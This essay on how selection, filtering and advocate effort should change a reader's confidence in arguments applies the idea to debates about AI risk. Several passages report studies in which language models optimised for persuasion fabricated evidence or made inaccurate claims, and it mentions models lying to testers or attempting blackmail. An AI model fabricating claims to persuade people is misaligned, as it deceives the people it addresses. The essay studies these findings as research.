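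Now suppose the advocate makes *n* independent attempts, throws away those in which the reader would find a fault, and shows one of the rest. If the claim is true, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *t*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *t*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ. The same reasoning with *f* gives the chance when the claim is false. A reader who sees one surviving argument, and nothing of the others, should therefore use

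likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ] ÷ [1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ]

The same argument, word for word, can raise a reader's confidence by different amounts depending on how many attempts the advocate made to find it. Suppose a reader initially gives the claim a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and each attempt yields a surviving argument with probability *t* = 0.6 if the claim is true and *f* = 0.1 if it is false. After one attempt, the ratio of these probabilities is 6, and the reader's confidence rises to 60 per cent. With five attempts, the advocate would find a surviving argument 99 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 41 per cent of the time if it were false, so the ratio is about 2.4 and confidence rises only to 38 per cent. With twenty attempts, even a false claim yields a surviving argument 88 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 1.14 and confidence rises only to 22 per cent.

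A more careful reader, who accepts an argument for a false claim only once in a thousand times, gets very different results:

| Attempts | Confidence if *f* = 0.1 | Confidence if *f* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 99% |
| 5 | 38% | 98% |
| 20 | 22% | 93% |
| 100 | 20% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 28% |

So origin matters less as checking improves. As a rough rule, the discount becomes severe when the number of attempts approaches 1 ÷ *f*, which is ten for the careless reader and a thousand for the careful one. If *f* were zero, the number of attempts would make no difference. OpenAI's model may have failed many times before it proved the Unique Games Conjecture, but those failures are no reason to doubt the proof that Lean accepted.

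The right-hand column shows that a careful reader who knows a company tried twenty arguments and published the best one should still be 93 per cent confident in the conclusion. A commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* was therefore wrong to propose that readers heavily discount any argument from a group that will make money if people believe it, whatever the quality of its evidence.

The table also shows confidence falling towards the starting point of 20 per cent, but not below it. As long as the reader is at least as likely to accept an argument for a true claim as for a false one, the ratio never drops below 1. The limiting case, where the ratio is 1, is the hired arguer in Yudkowsky's auction, who can always find something to say for box B. The reader would need some further reason to go below 20 per cent, as Klement's asymmetry would lead us to expect.

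An argument's origin gives the reader a clue to *n*, the number of attempts behind it. A large staff and a conclusion settled in advance suggest many attempts. Someone who would have published the opposite conclusion if the first argument had failed has probably made few.

### The same formula in medical research

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses the same formula for the case where several teams study the same question and at least one reports a positive result. There, *t* is a study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and *f* is its chance of a false positive, usually 5 per cent.

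In Ioannidis's example, researchers test 100,000 genetic variants, about ten of which are really linked to schizophrenia. Any one variant therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being linked. With power of 60 per cent, a positive result from a single team raises that chance to about 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run similar studies and one of them reports a positive result, the chance is only about 2.5 in 10,000 by his formula (he prints 1.5). None of the researchers has to be dishonest for this to happen. If people hear only about the success, it is equally weak evidence whether it came from one of ten disinterested teams or from one advocate who made ten attempts.

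Ioannidis treats bias separately, as the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive. The same idea applies to arguments. Suppose an advocate makes a single attempt, but polishes it so well that the reader misses half the faults they would otherwise have noticed. Then *t* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and *f* rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the reader's confidence should rise from 20 per cent to only 27 per cent. A reader may therefore need to discount a skilful writer's argument heavily even if the writer has not made many attempts.

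### What changes if the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty versions of one idea are likely to survive or fail together, and if they always do, they count as one attempt and the reader's confidence should be 60 per cent. Real advocates' attempts are usually partly independent. A think tank that commissions papers from an economist, an engineer and a historian makes more independent attempts than one that rewrites the same paper for each new audience.

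It also assumes that the reader knows *n*. A reader who doesn't should average the chances of seeing a surviving argument across the possible values of *n*, rather than average the final confidence levels. Suppose one attempt and twenty attempts seem equally likely. Averaging their confidence levels, 60 and 22 per cent, would give 41 per cent, but the right answer is 29 per cent. Advocates who make twenty attempts are more likely to produce a persuasive argument, especially when the claim is false, so seeing one is some evidence that its author made many attempts.

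The rule that the discount stops at the starting point holds only if the reader also knows nothing about how the other attempts turned out. If the advocate made five attempts and the reader learns that four of them failed, the reader's confidence should drop from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, because a true claim should have produced about three survivors, not one.

Finally, the formula covers only one check, the one the advocate was trying to pass. A new check can restore much of the confidence that the selection removed. Suppose a second reader, equally good but prone to different mistakes, examines the argument that survived twenty attempts and also finds no fault. The advocate did not choose the argument to get past this reader, so the full ratio of 6 applies, and confidence rises from 22 to 63 per cent. Replication is the equivalent in research. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007),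 in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accepted Ioannidis's argument and showed that a positive finding is more likely to be true once it has been replicated. They also cited a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times held up consistently.

### When a strong advocate has only weak arguments

An argument for a claim can lower a reader's confidence in it if the reader had good reason to expect a stronger argument. Suppose a skilled and motivated advocate always offers the strongest argument they find, and would find a strong one 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. When they found no strong argument, they would find a weak one 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 60 per cent if it were false. The chance that they offer only a weak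 argument is then 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, if the claim is true, and 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, if it is false. This outcome is about 0.43 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so a reader who gave the claim a 20 per cent chance should lower that to about 10 per cent.

If a passer-by who had never studied the question offered the same weak argument, the reader should take it at face value. The ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and the reader's confidence would rise to 27 per cent.

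*James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) uses this kind of reasoning to explain how faint praise can count against someone. If a referee says only that James is polite and punctual, we infer that there was nothing better to say.

Samuel Barnett (not the Barnett of Mechanize), Griffiths and Hawkins tested whether people reason like this in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022). Their game used five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wins if a judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, the other wins if the judge decides that they average less, and each may show the judge one stick. Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick. Six inches is more than five, but if that stick is the longest, the average of all five is unlikely to exceed five inches, because the other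 four would have to average more than 4.75 inches with none longer than six.

The experimenters first asked 723 people which stick they thought a contestant would choose to show. The participants then acted as judges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the contestant's side was to be right. Weak evidence backfired only among the 485 who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing a weak stick, they gave an average rating of 34.7, well below the neutral 50, while the other 238 averaged 50.1.

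Weak arguments can also do harm for a less rational reason. In four experiments on political and health topics, *The paradox of argument strength* (2024) found that adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made the whole case less persuasive. The paper's explanation is that people form an overall impression by averaging. A reader who has already checked the strong argument shouldn't do this, because adding weak arguments doesn't make the strong one any worse.

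In the AI dispute, the inference from weak arguments needs care. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no empirical evidence in their book. Yudkowsky and Soares are certainly motivated to present any they have, so a reader who agrees with the complaint might count the lack of evidence against them. But the book is for general readers, and they may have left out technical material for that reason. How much the lack counts also depends on how much evidence we should expect to see today if they were right. Similarly, if a company has every reason to show its systems are safe but publishes only vague assurances, that should lower a reader's confidence in their safety, unless the company has another reason to withhold details, such as keeping them from competitors.

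### How often readers accept bad arguments

All these calculations depend on *t* and *f*, and experiments with chatbots give some idea of how close together they can be. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) chose 30 hard questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. People answered them all, then discussed five with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Across four experiments, the researchers found little advantage for arguing the true side, except when people were already very confident in their own answer.

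Jones and colleagues also varied the adviser's track record, which is part of an argument's origin. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they went along with a previously accurate adviser 67 per cent of the time and with a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the accurate adviser persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 48 per cent. So people discounted a consistently wrong adviser when they could see the record, but had trouble recognising one from the arguments alone.

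In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report something similar for politics. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The share of a persuader's factual claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also associated with persuasion about as closely as accurate ones were.

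These results probably exaggerate how badly a serious reader would do. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and participants in the political study were chatting for a survey, typically for about 14 minutes. Someone who spends a week on an essay and looks up its references should have a much lower *f*. But many people come across arguments about AI much as the participants did, in a conversation or a quick read, and nobody tells them afterwards who was right.

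### What happens when someone optimises for persuasion

An advocate who chooses arguments for their effect on readers might unintentionally choose less accurate ones. The largest test of this so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers used another model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

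The most persuasive instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions.

One of their methods is almost the same as the advocate with *n* attempts. At each turn of the conversation, a model drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The drop is small, but nobody had asked the models to be less accurate. When the researchers combined everything that made the models most persuasive, 30 per cent of claims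 were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

People don't seem to have been persuaded because the claims were false. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered most, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The later study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) supports this. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than the debaters. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and human-length messages, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

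Training a model on its successes can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience picked the one it preferred from each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. Undesirable content, such as misrepresentation and disinformation, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.0 per cent for one model but fell from 7.8 to 6.6 per cent for the other. The share of the first model's sales pitches that misrepresented products rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, although its pitches won hardly any more often.

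Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. Using trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, they had one language model act as prosecutor and another as juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it invented something. They rewarded it almost entirely for how far it moved the juror towards conviction. After 100 steps of training against a sceptical juror, it went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Adding penalties for dishonest methods and guidance on honest ones reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The prosecutors were small models and the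 juror was also a model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to human audiences.

Newer models may not have to give up accuracy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra the most persuasive instruction from the 2025 experiments and had it talk with 1,500 British adults about 60 of the same issues. It made nearly three times as many claims per message as the models in the earlier study had on average, and 95.7 per cent of its claims were accurate. It still moved opinions by about 13 points. This was one model with one instruction, but it shows that a highly persuasive advocate can be accurate almost all the time. (A case can still mislead by leaving out the counterarguments.)

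Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured how people react when they learn about an argument's origin. Labeling the content as AI-generated made no meaningful difference. Some participants saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it had to argue for and the order to hide its purpose. For them the shift was 6.3 points, about half as large as without the instructions. On average, then, people who knew they were talking to a committed advocate discounted its case but did not turn against its conclusion, which is how they should respond according to the formula. Whether half was the right discount depends on how many of the chatbot's arguments they could check.

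### Cheap drafts and large *n*

Before language models, the effort of writing limited the number of attempts. A lobbying firm could produce dozens of drafts, and a lone essayist might manage three. The 2025 experiments used twelve drafts per turn, or more than eighty over an average conversation of seven turns. An advocate with a modest budget could now produce a thousand drafts of an essay and have a model choose the one readers are least likely to fault. If the drafts were independent, even the careful reader in the table, who accepts one bad argument in a thousand, would end at 28 per cent instead of 99.

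Drafts from one model tend to reuse the same few ideas, so they are not independent, and the true discount is smaller than that. It is also harder to estimate than it once was, because a reader can no longer safely assume that an author with no staff made few attempts, whether that author campaigns against AI or is enthusiastic about it.

Readers can use the same technology to look up references and search for errors, which lowers *f*. This works best when the advocate has not used the same checker. If an advocate runs all thousand drafts past a popular AI model and publishes one in which it finds no fault, readers can learn little from that model's approval. A different model, or a person who knows the field, would be a better second check.

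## Arguments and findings that were never looked for or never shown

A reader can check every step of an argument, find no errors, and still reach the wrong conclusion because nobody mentioned the opposing considerations. Most arguments about AI carry this risk because they are inductive.

Suppose an AI company truthfully announces that its new model refused to help with a cyberattack in each of forty tests. Those refusals are some evidence that the model is safe. But the announcement is misleading if the company ran two hundred tests and the model helped in most of the others. A campaign group could mislead people in the same way by publishing three transcripts in which a model lied to its testers and leaving out three thousand in which it didn't, though even three lies may be cause for alarm.

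Filtered evidence is evidence that someone has selected before showing it to us. It can consist entirely of true statements and good arguments, so checking it for mistakes won't reveal what was left out.

### What was said, and why that was chosen

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) returns to the hired arguer and the two boxes, but now the buyer can't look at the boxes and the law forbids the arguer to say anything false. Everything the arguer says is then real evidence. But if the arguer has enough signs to choose from, a buyer who takes each one at face value will end up believing whatever the arguer was paid to argue.

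Yudkowsky's solution is for the buyer to update on the arguer's choice to say something, as well as on what he said. He illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each tail has a ratio of ½. Someone flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How confident should a listener be that the coin favours heads?

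Yudkowsky answers that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, and the listener should be 89 per cent confident. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the ratio is 2³ ÷ 2⁷, or 1/16, and confidence falls to 6 per cent. If the speaker names three randomly chosen heads whenever there are at least three, the listener learns only that there were at least three. That happens 99.7 per cent of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70 per cent of the time with one that favours tails, so confidence should rise only to 59 per cent.

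In general, the listener should use

likelihood ratio = P(the speaker's rule produces this report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(the speaker's rule produces this report, if the claim is false)

The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host then opens door 2, which is empty. Whether the contestant should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, he opens door 2 half the time when the money is behind door 1 and every time when it is behind door 3. Door 3 is therefore twice as likely to have the money, and the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If he opens a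 door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the contestant should keep door 1.

### When the arguer stops talking

Yudkowsky explained in the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that a listener's confidence should rise with each point an arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because until then the arguer might have had more points to make.

The coin example shows how large the drop can be. Suppose an arguer wants us to think the coin favours heads, so he reads out every head from the ten flips, in random order, and then stops.

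| Heads read out | Confidence on hearing the latest | Confidence if he then stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 59% | 6% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% |

To draw a conclusion from how little an arguer says, the listener has to know roughly how much someone with a good case would have found to say. Another commenter pointed out that stopping is weaker evidence when the arguer stops for some reason other than running out of points. A newspaper column on AI may make only three points because it has room for only three, but if a 300-page book makes only three, it is more likely that the arguer had no more to make.

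Courts deal with filtering by hearing from two opposing sides. The prosecution and the defence each have a motive to present the evidence that helps them, so in theory the court sees all of it. Yudkowsky thinks that when a question has only two possible answers, this is almost as good as having one curious inquirer, but he warns that many questions have more than two sides. The method also requires both sides to search about equally hard for evidence.

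Yudkowsky adds that people annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already, including the best points on their own side. They have no reason to imagine further points in their favour that they haven't heard, so they should give the argument full weight. People hearing about a subject for the first time, and from only one side, most need to allow for filtering.

### The doubters who leave

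Evidence can be filtered even when no one chooses what to show. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who belonged to a team called Samotsvety, argues in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that this has happened with arguments about AI danger. He took the danger seriously and put the chance of "doom" at around 10 per cent, but thought that people who were nearly certain of it had made a mistake somewhere. One of his reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent a long time producing convincing arguments for danger, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against it.

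Sempere quotes a discussion among his teammates that compares arguments about AI risk to Christian apologetics, the defence of Christian doctrine by argument. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents of apologetics, so a fair-minded visitor will find that the apologists have an answer to every common objection and that most objectors have never heard the answers. Similarly, someone who hears the case for AI danger and thinks the chance is less than one in a million is unlikely to spend years refuting it. If we asked for their reasons, they would probably give poor ones, because they had never worked on them. After years of work, their case might have been much better.

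The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in an online comment that people take less part in the debate about AI if they expect it to matter less than others do, because they see less to gain from it and less to fear. A newcomer therefore mostly hears from people who think AI will transform the world, whether for better or worse.

Sempere refers readers to *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell that describes how such a community can form. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How compelling each person finds the arguments depends on their true strength plus a random error. Those who find them too weak lose interest. The others stay, raise their remaining objections, and hear a second round of arguments in reply, then a third. After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments well believe the claim, because only people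 who found the earlier arguments persuasive heard the later ones.

Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, and each step convinces 80 per cent of those who hear it. Of 1,000 people who hear the first step, 800 go on to the second, 640 to the third, 512 to the fourth and about 410 to the fifth. About 328 end up believing the claim, so two-thirds of those who started were not convinced. The believers can still truthfully say that four-fifths of those who heard the whole case agree with them, and that whichever step a particular sceptic rejected, most people who considered that step accepted it.

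This arithmetic is the same whether or not the claim is true, so "almost everyone who has really studied the arguments is worried" is much weaker evidence than it appears. The share of starters who stayed to the end would be more informative, since better arguments should lose fewer people. If each step convinced 95 per cent, about 774 of the 1,000 would believe the claim. But nobody records who lost interest, so the actual share is unknown.

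A bad early step in an argument makes the problem worse, because it drives away people who might have found faults in the later steps. Abrasive writing also makes it worse, because critics stop reading and the writer may then notice only that nobody has refuted him.

Trammell thought that most people picked at random and made to hear all the arguments would not be persuaded. The organisers of a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity came fairly close to trying this. Forecasters with excellent records discussed AI with specialists who were worried about it, and did not become much more worried. The organisers later gave some of the more sceptical forecasters further exposure to the arguments, again with little effect. This fits Trammell's account, although choosing sceptics for the second attempt also filtered the participants.

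The same thing can happen among people who build AI. Engineers who think their work may kill everyone are less likely to take a job at an AI company and more likely to resign from one. Most of the staff will therefore be people who have heard the arguments for danger and are willing to work there anyway.

### Replies to Sempere and Trammell

One reply from people who worry about AI is that doubters may not have made less effort. There are far more machine learning researchers than people who study AI catastrophe, and many of those researchers would like to show that their field is safe. More total effort may have gone into arguments against danger, but it may have been shallower, enough to win an argument at work or fill an opinion column. This is plausible, but it supports Sempere's argument as much as it weakens it. A thousand people who each think about a question for an hour will mostly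 find the same few objections, and none of them will find one that takes a year to work out.

Another reply is that people have been arguing about AI danger for decades, so even a large difference in effort no longer matters much, because extra effort turns up fewer new arguments as the search goes on. Suppose each side has ten arguments to find, each unit of effort halves, on average, the number it has yet to find, and one side works ten times as hard as the other. If the efforts are 10 units and 1 unit, the first side finds practically all its arguments and the second finds five. If they are 50 and 5, the second side finds 9.7, and the difference almost disappears.

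This reply would be convincing if the set of arguments had stayed the same. But Sempere notes that much of the early work on AI danger imagined systems unlike the ones companies later built, and he isn't sure which of the old concerns still apply. New kinds of AI give both sides new arguments to look for, so a decades-old debate may still be at an early stage on some points.

Sempere's own teammates made the most important reply, which is that a true but unpopular view would look the same at first. The first scientists to hold a correct new theory are also a small group, surrounded by people not interested enough to answer them. Supporters of evolution compiled long lists of answers to creationists, and were right. Trammell's process therefore shows that having more arguments is weak evidence of being right when the two sides have not looked equally hard. It can't show that AI is safe, or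 even that the arguments for danger are bad.

Sempere's teammates suggested looking at evidence that depends less on who stayed, such as whether people tend to move towards one side as they become better informed. It would also help to know whether a group would have published the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out to build advanced AI as fast as possible and became pessimistic within a few years. We wouldn't expect that change from people who looked only for reasons to worry, though it doesn't show that the organisation was right.

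### Eight arguments against two

A simple example shows how much a difference in effort can matter. Suppose there are ten findable arguments that AI is dangerous and ten that it is not. All twenty are good and independent of one another, and each has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of its side. The worriers have found eight of their arguments, while the doubters have found two of theirs. A reader who starts at even odds and counts the arguments they have heard gets

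2⁸ ÷ 2² = 64

or odds of 64 to 1 that AI is dangerous, a probability of 98 per cent.

Now suppose the reader knows that each side has ten arguments and that the worriers have found more of theirs only because they searched harder. Two arguments for danger and eight against it have not been found. Counting them too gives 2¹⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰, or 1, so the reader should stay at even odds.

The reader has not discounted any of the eight arguments for danger. Every argument presented here deserves its full weight, and so do the ones that nobody has found yet. This differs from the discount for an advocate who made many attempts, which allows for the chance that the argument presented has a hidden fault.

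In real disputes, nobody knows how many arguments are left to find, but a reader may be able to roughly estimate the share each side has found from how many people have looked and for how long. Dividing the number found by that share gives a rough estimate of the total. If the worriers have found eight arguments, and those are 80 per cent of the arguments on their side, they have ten in all. The conclusion then depends on how thoroughly the doubters have searched.

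| Share the doubters have found | Estimated arguments against danger | Odds that AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 40% | 5 | 32 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.5 | about 180 to 1 |

In the bottom row, where both sides have searched equally well, the simple count of 64 to 1 is too low, because most of the missing arguments probably favour danger too. So a reader who mentions selection effects and then returns to even odds has assumed the top row without arguing for it.

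The top row is also uncertain because it rests on only two arguments. If the doubters have a one in five chance of finding each argument, they will find exactly two 30 per cent of the time when there are ten to find, 20 per cent of the time when there are five, and 23 per cent of the time when there are fifteen. Even odds may be the best estimate for now, but it will probably change a lot once somebody does the missing search.

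### The money behind AI companies

The doubters in Sempere's account have no organisation devoted to finding arguments for their side. But people who want few restrictions on AI development have the support of some of the world's richest companies. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion.

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found from disclosure records that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied the US government on AI at least once in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year. Meta alone had 89 lobbyists, roughly one for every six members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up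 Victories*.

The spending has continued to grow. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million that quarter. AI companies, executives and investors donated even more to political groups before the 2026 midterms, over $180 million by Campaign Legal Center's count.

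Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was exaggerating when he said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" (quoted by POGO). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In their biggest fight, over a congressional seat in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the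 Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections.

These sums are also weak evidence of how hard anyone has looked for arguments. A lobbyist may spend the year on chip exports or data centres and never discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and an attack advertisement adds no new arguments. Lobbying mostly repeats existing arguments to people with power. A senator who has heard two arguments a hundred times from lobbyists, and eight others once, may have the opposite impression from someone who reads online forums where people worry about AI.

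So Sempere's complaint and the complaint about company money can both be correct, because the imbalances they describe affect different audiences. Worried people may have done more of the patient work on arguments about catastrophe, often with grants from donors who share their worry, while companies have done more to bring their case to politicians.

Companies also control evidence that nobody else has. They run many of the tests on their own models, often before anyone outside can use them, and they can decide which results to publish. Anyone with enough time can look for a missing argument, but an outsider can't work out an unpublished test result by reasoning alone.

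### Sponsored trials in medicine

Researchers have measured the effect of a source's interests most thoroughly in medicine. Many companies pay for trials of their own drugs, and other funders pay for trials of similar drugs, so researchers can compare the results.

The main summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

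Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 other trials had favourable results, we would expect about 64 in 100 sponsored trials to have them. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83. There was too little evidence on harms to draw a conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

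They also checked whether the sponsored trials were worse by the usual standards, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly and kept track of them afterwards. They found no difference, except that sponsored trials more often did well at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). A reader who looked for the usual faults would have found no reason to trust the sponsored trials less, and might even have preferred them.

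A trial can favour its sponsor without containing an obvious fault or a false number. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lundh and colleagues mention ways this can happen, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis and the selective reporting of good results. A company can compare its new drug with a placebo, or with a low dose of a rival drug. The drug may really beat the placebo, but doctors want to know how it compares with the best existing treatment. The company can also run ten trials and publish only the three that went well, which leaves doctors in the same position as the listener who hears about three heads.

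*Negative pressure wound therapy* illustrates how hard this is to detect. One manufacturer had sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials of this treatment, which applies suction to wounds. The paper lists unsuitable comparisons and restrictions on publication among the problems that others have linked to sponsorship, but concludes that the available data could not show whether sponsorship had affected the results for this treatment.

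Companies may pay for trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success, in which case more of their drugs really would work, and this would innocently explain part of the difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry, or 92 per cent, compared with 80 per cent of trials with mixed funding. But doctors probably cite successful trials more often, so both figures are probably higher than they would be among all trials.

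Even if the whole difference is bias, a reader can't work out from a risk ratio of 1.27 alone how much to discount a sponsored trial. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials have favourable results for 80 per cent of those that do and 20 per cent of those that don't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises confidence that a drug works from 50 to 80 per cent. Sponsorship raises the overall rate of favourable results from 50 to 63.5 per cent. If all the extra favourable results are for drugs that don't work, the rate for those drugs rises to 47 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7, and confidence rises only to 63 per cent. If the extra results are split evenly between drugs that work and drugs that don't, confidence rises to 74 per cent. In both cases a favourable sponsored trial is still evidence that the drug works.

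### How far this applies to AI

The same methods are easy to use in arguments about AI risk, and they can be used without publishing anything false. An AI company can choose which dangers to test for, which rival model to use as a comparison and which results to put in its announcement. A group that wants to raise the alarm can try twenty scenarios and publish only the one in which the model attempted blackmail.

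The figure of 1.27 can't be applied to arguments about AI risk. *Epistemic Corruption* explains that researchers could measure the effect in medicine because most trial reports declare who paid for the trial, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. Essays about whether AI will cause a catastrophe have neither advantage. Basic medical research is closer to drug trials than arguments about AI are, but even there much less is known about sponsorship, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, which nonetheless finds the available evidence worrying.

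A reader can estimate how many AI test results are missing in the same way as missing arguments. Suppose a company publishes 90 per cent of its reassuring results and 10 per cent of its alarming ones. If it has published three reassuring results and one alarming one, it has probably had about three reassuring results and ten alarming ones. If a campaign group with the opposite habit has published three alarming results and one reassuring one, it has probably had about ten reassuring results. In both cases, the estimate of what is missing depends mostly on the one result that went against the publisher's interest.

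Outsiders seldom know these percentages. Medical researchers partly remedy this by registering a trial before it begins, so that others can notice if the results never appear. If AI companies and their critics also listed their tests before running them, readers could count the missing results instead of guessing at them from the publisher's motives.

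## Whether it matters that an argument came after the evidence

Suppose a company publishes the results of every test it has run, and a writer then produces a theory that fits them all. Many readers would be less impressed than if the writer had stated the theory before the tests were run. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether those readers are right.

Accommodation means building a theory or argument to fit facts already known. A theory predicts a fact if it fits the fact without having been designed to. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines the terms this way, so a theory can predict a fact that was already known. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but many philosophers say that general relativity predicted it, because Einstein seems not to have used the oddity to build the theory.

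If the same data support a theory less when it was built to fit them, then how the theory was discovered seems to affect how well it is justified.

### Does only the fit count?

Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. The first predicts a result from her theory, and the prediction succeeds. The second collects evidence and alters her theory to match. The third secretly does the same, then publicly "predicts" the result she already has in her lab. Most people feel she has cheated. But if all that counts is how well a theory fits the data, she has lied only about an irrelevant detail.

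John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both thought it didn't matter whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Mill's remark that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar". Keynes argued that predictions impress people because anyone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it. That reason strengthens the hypothesis, and a guess made without one is no stronger for having come first.

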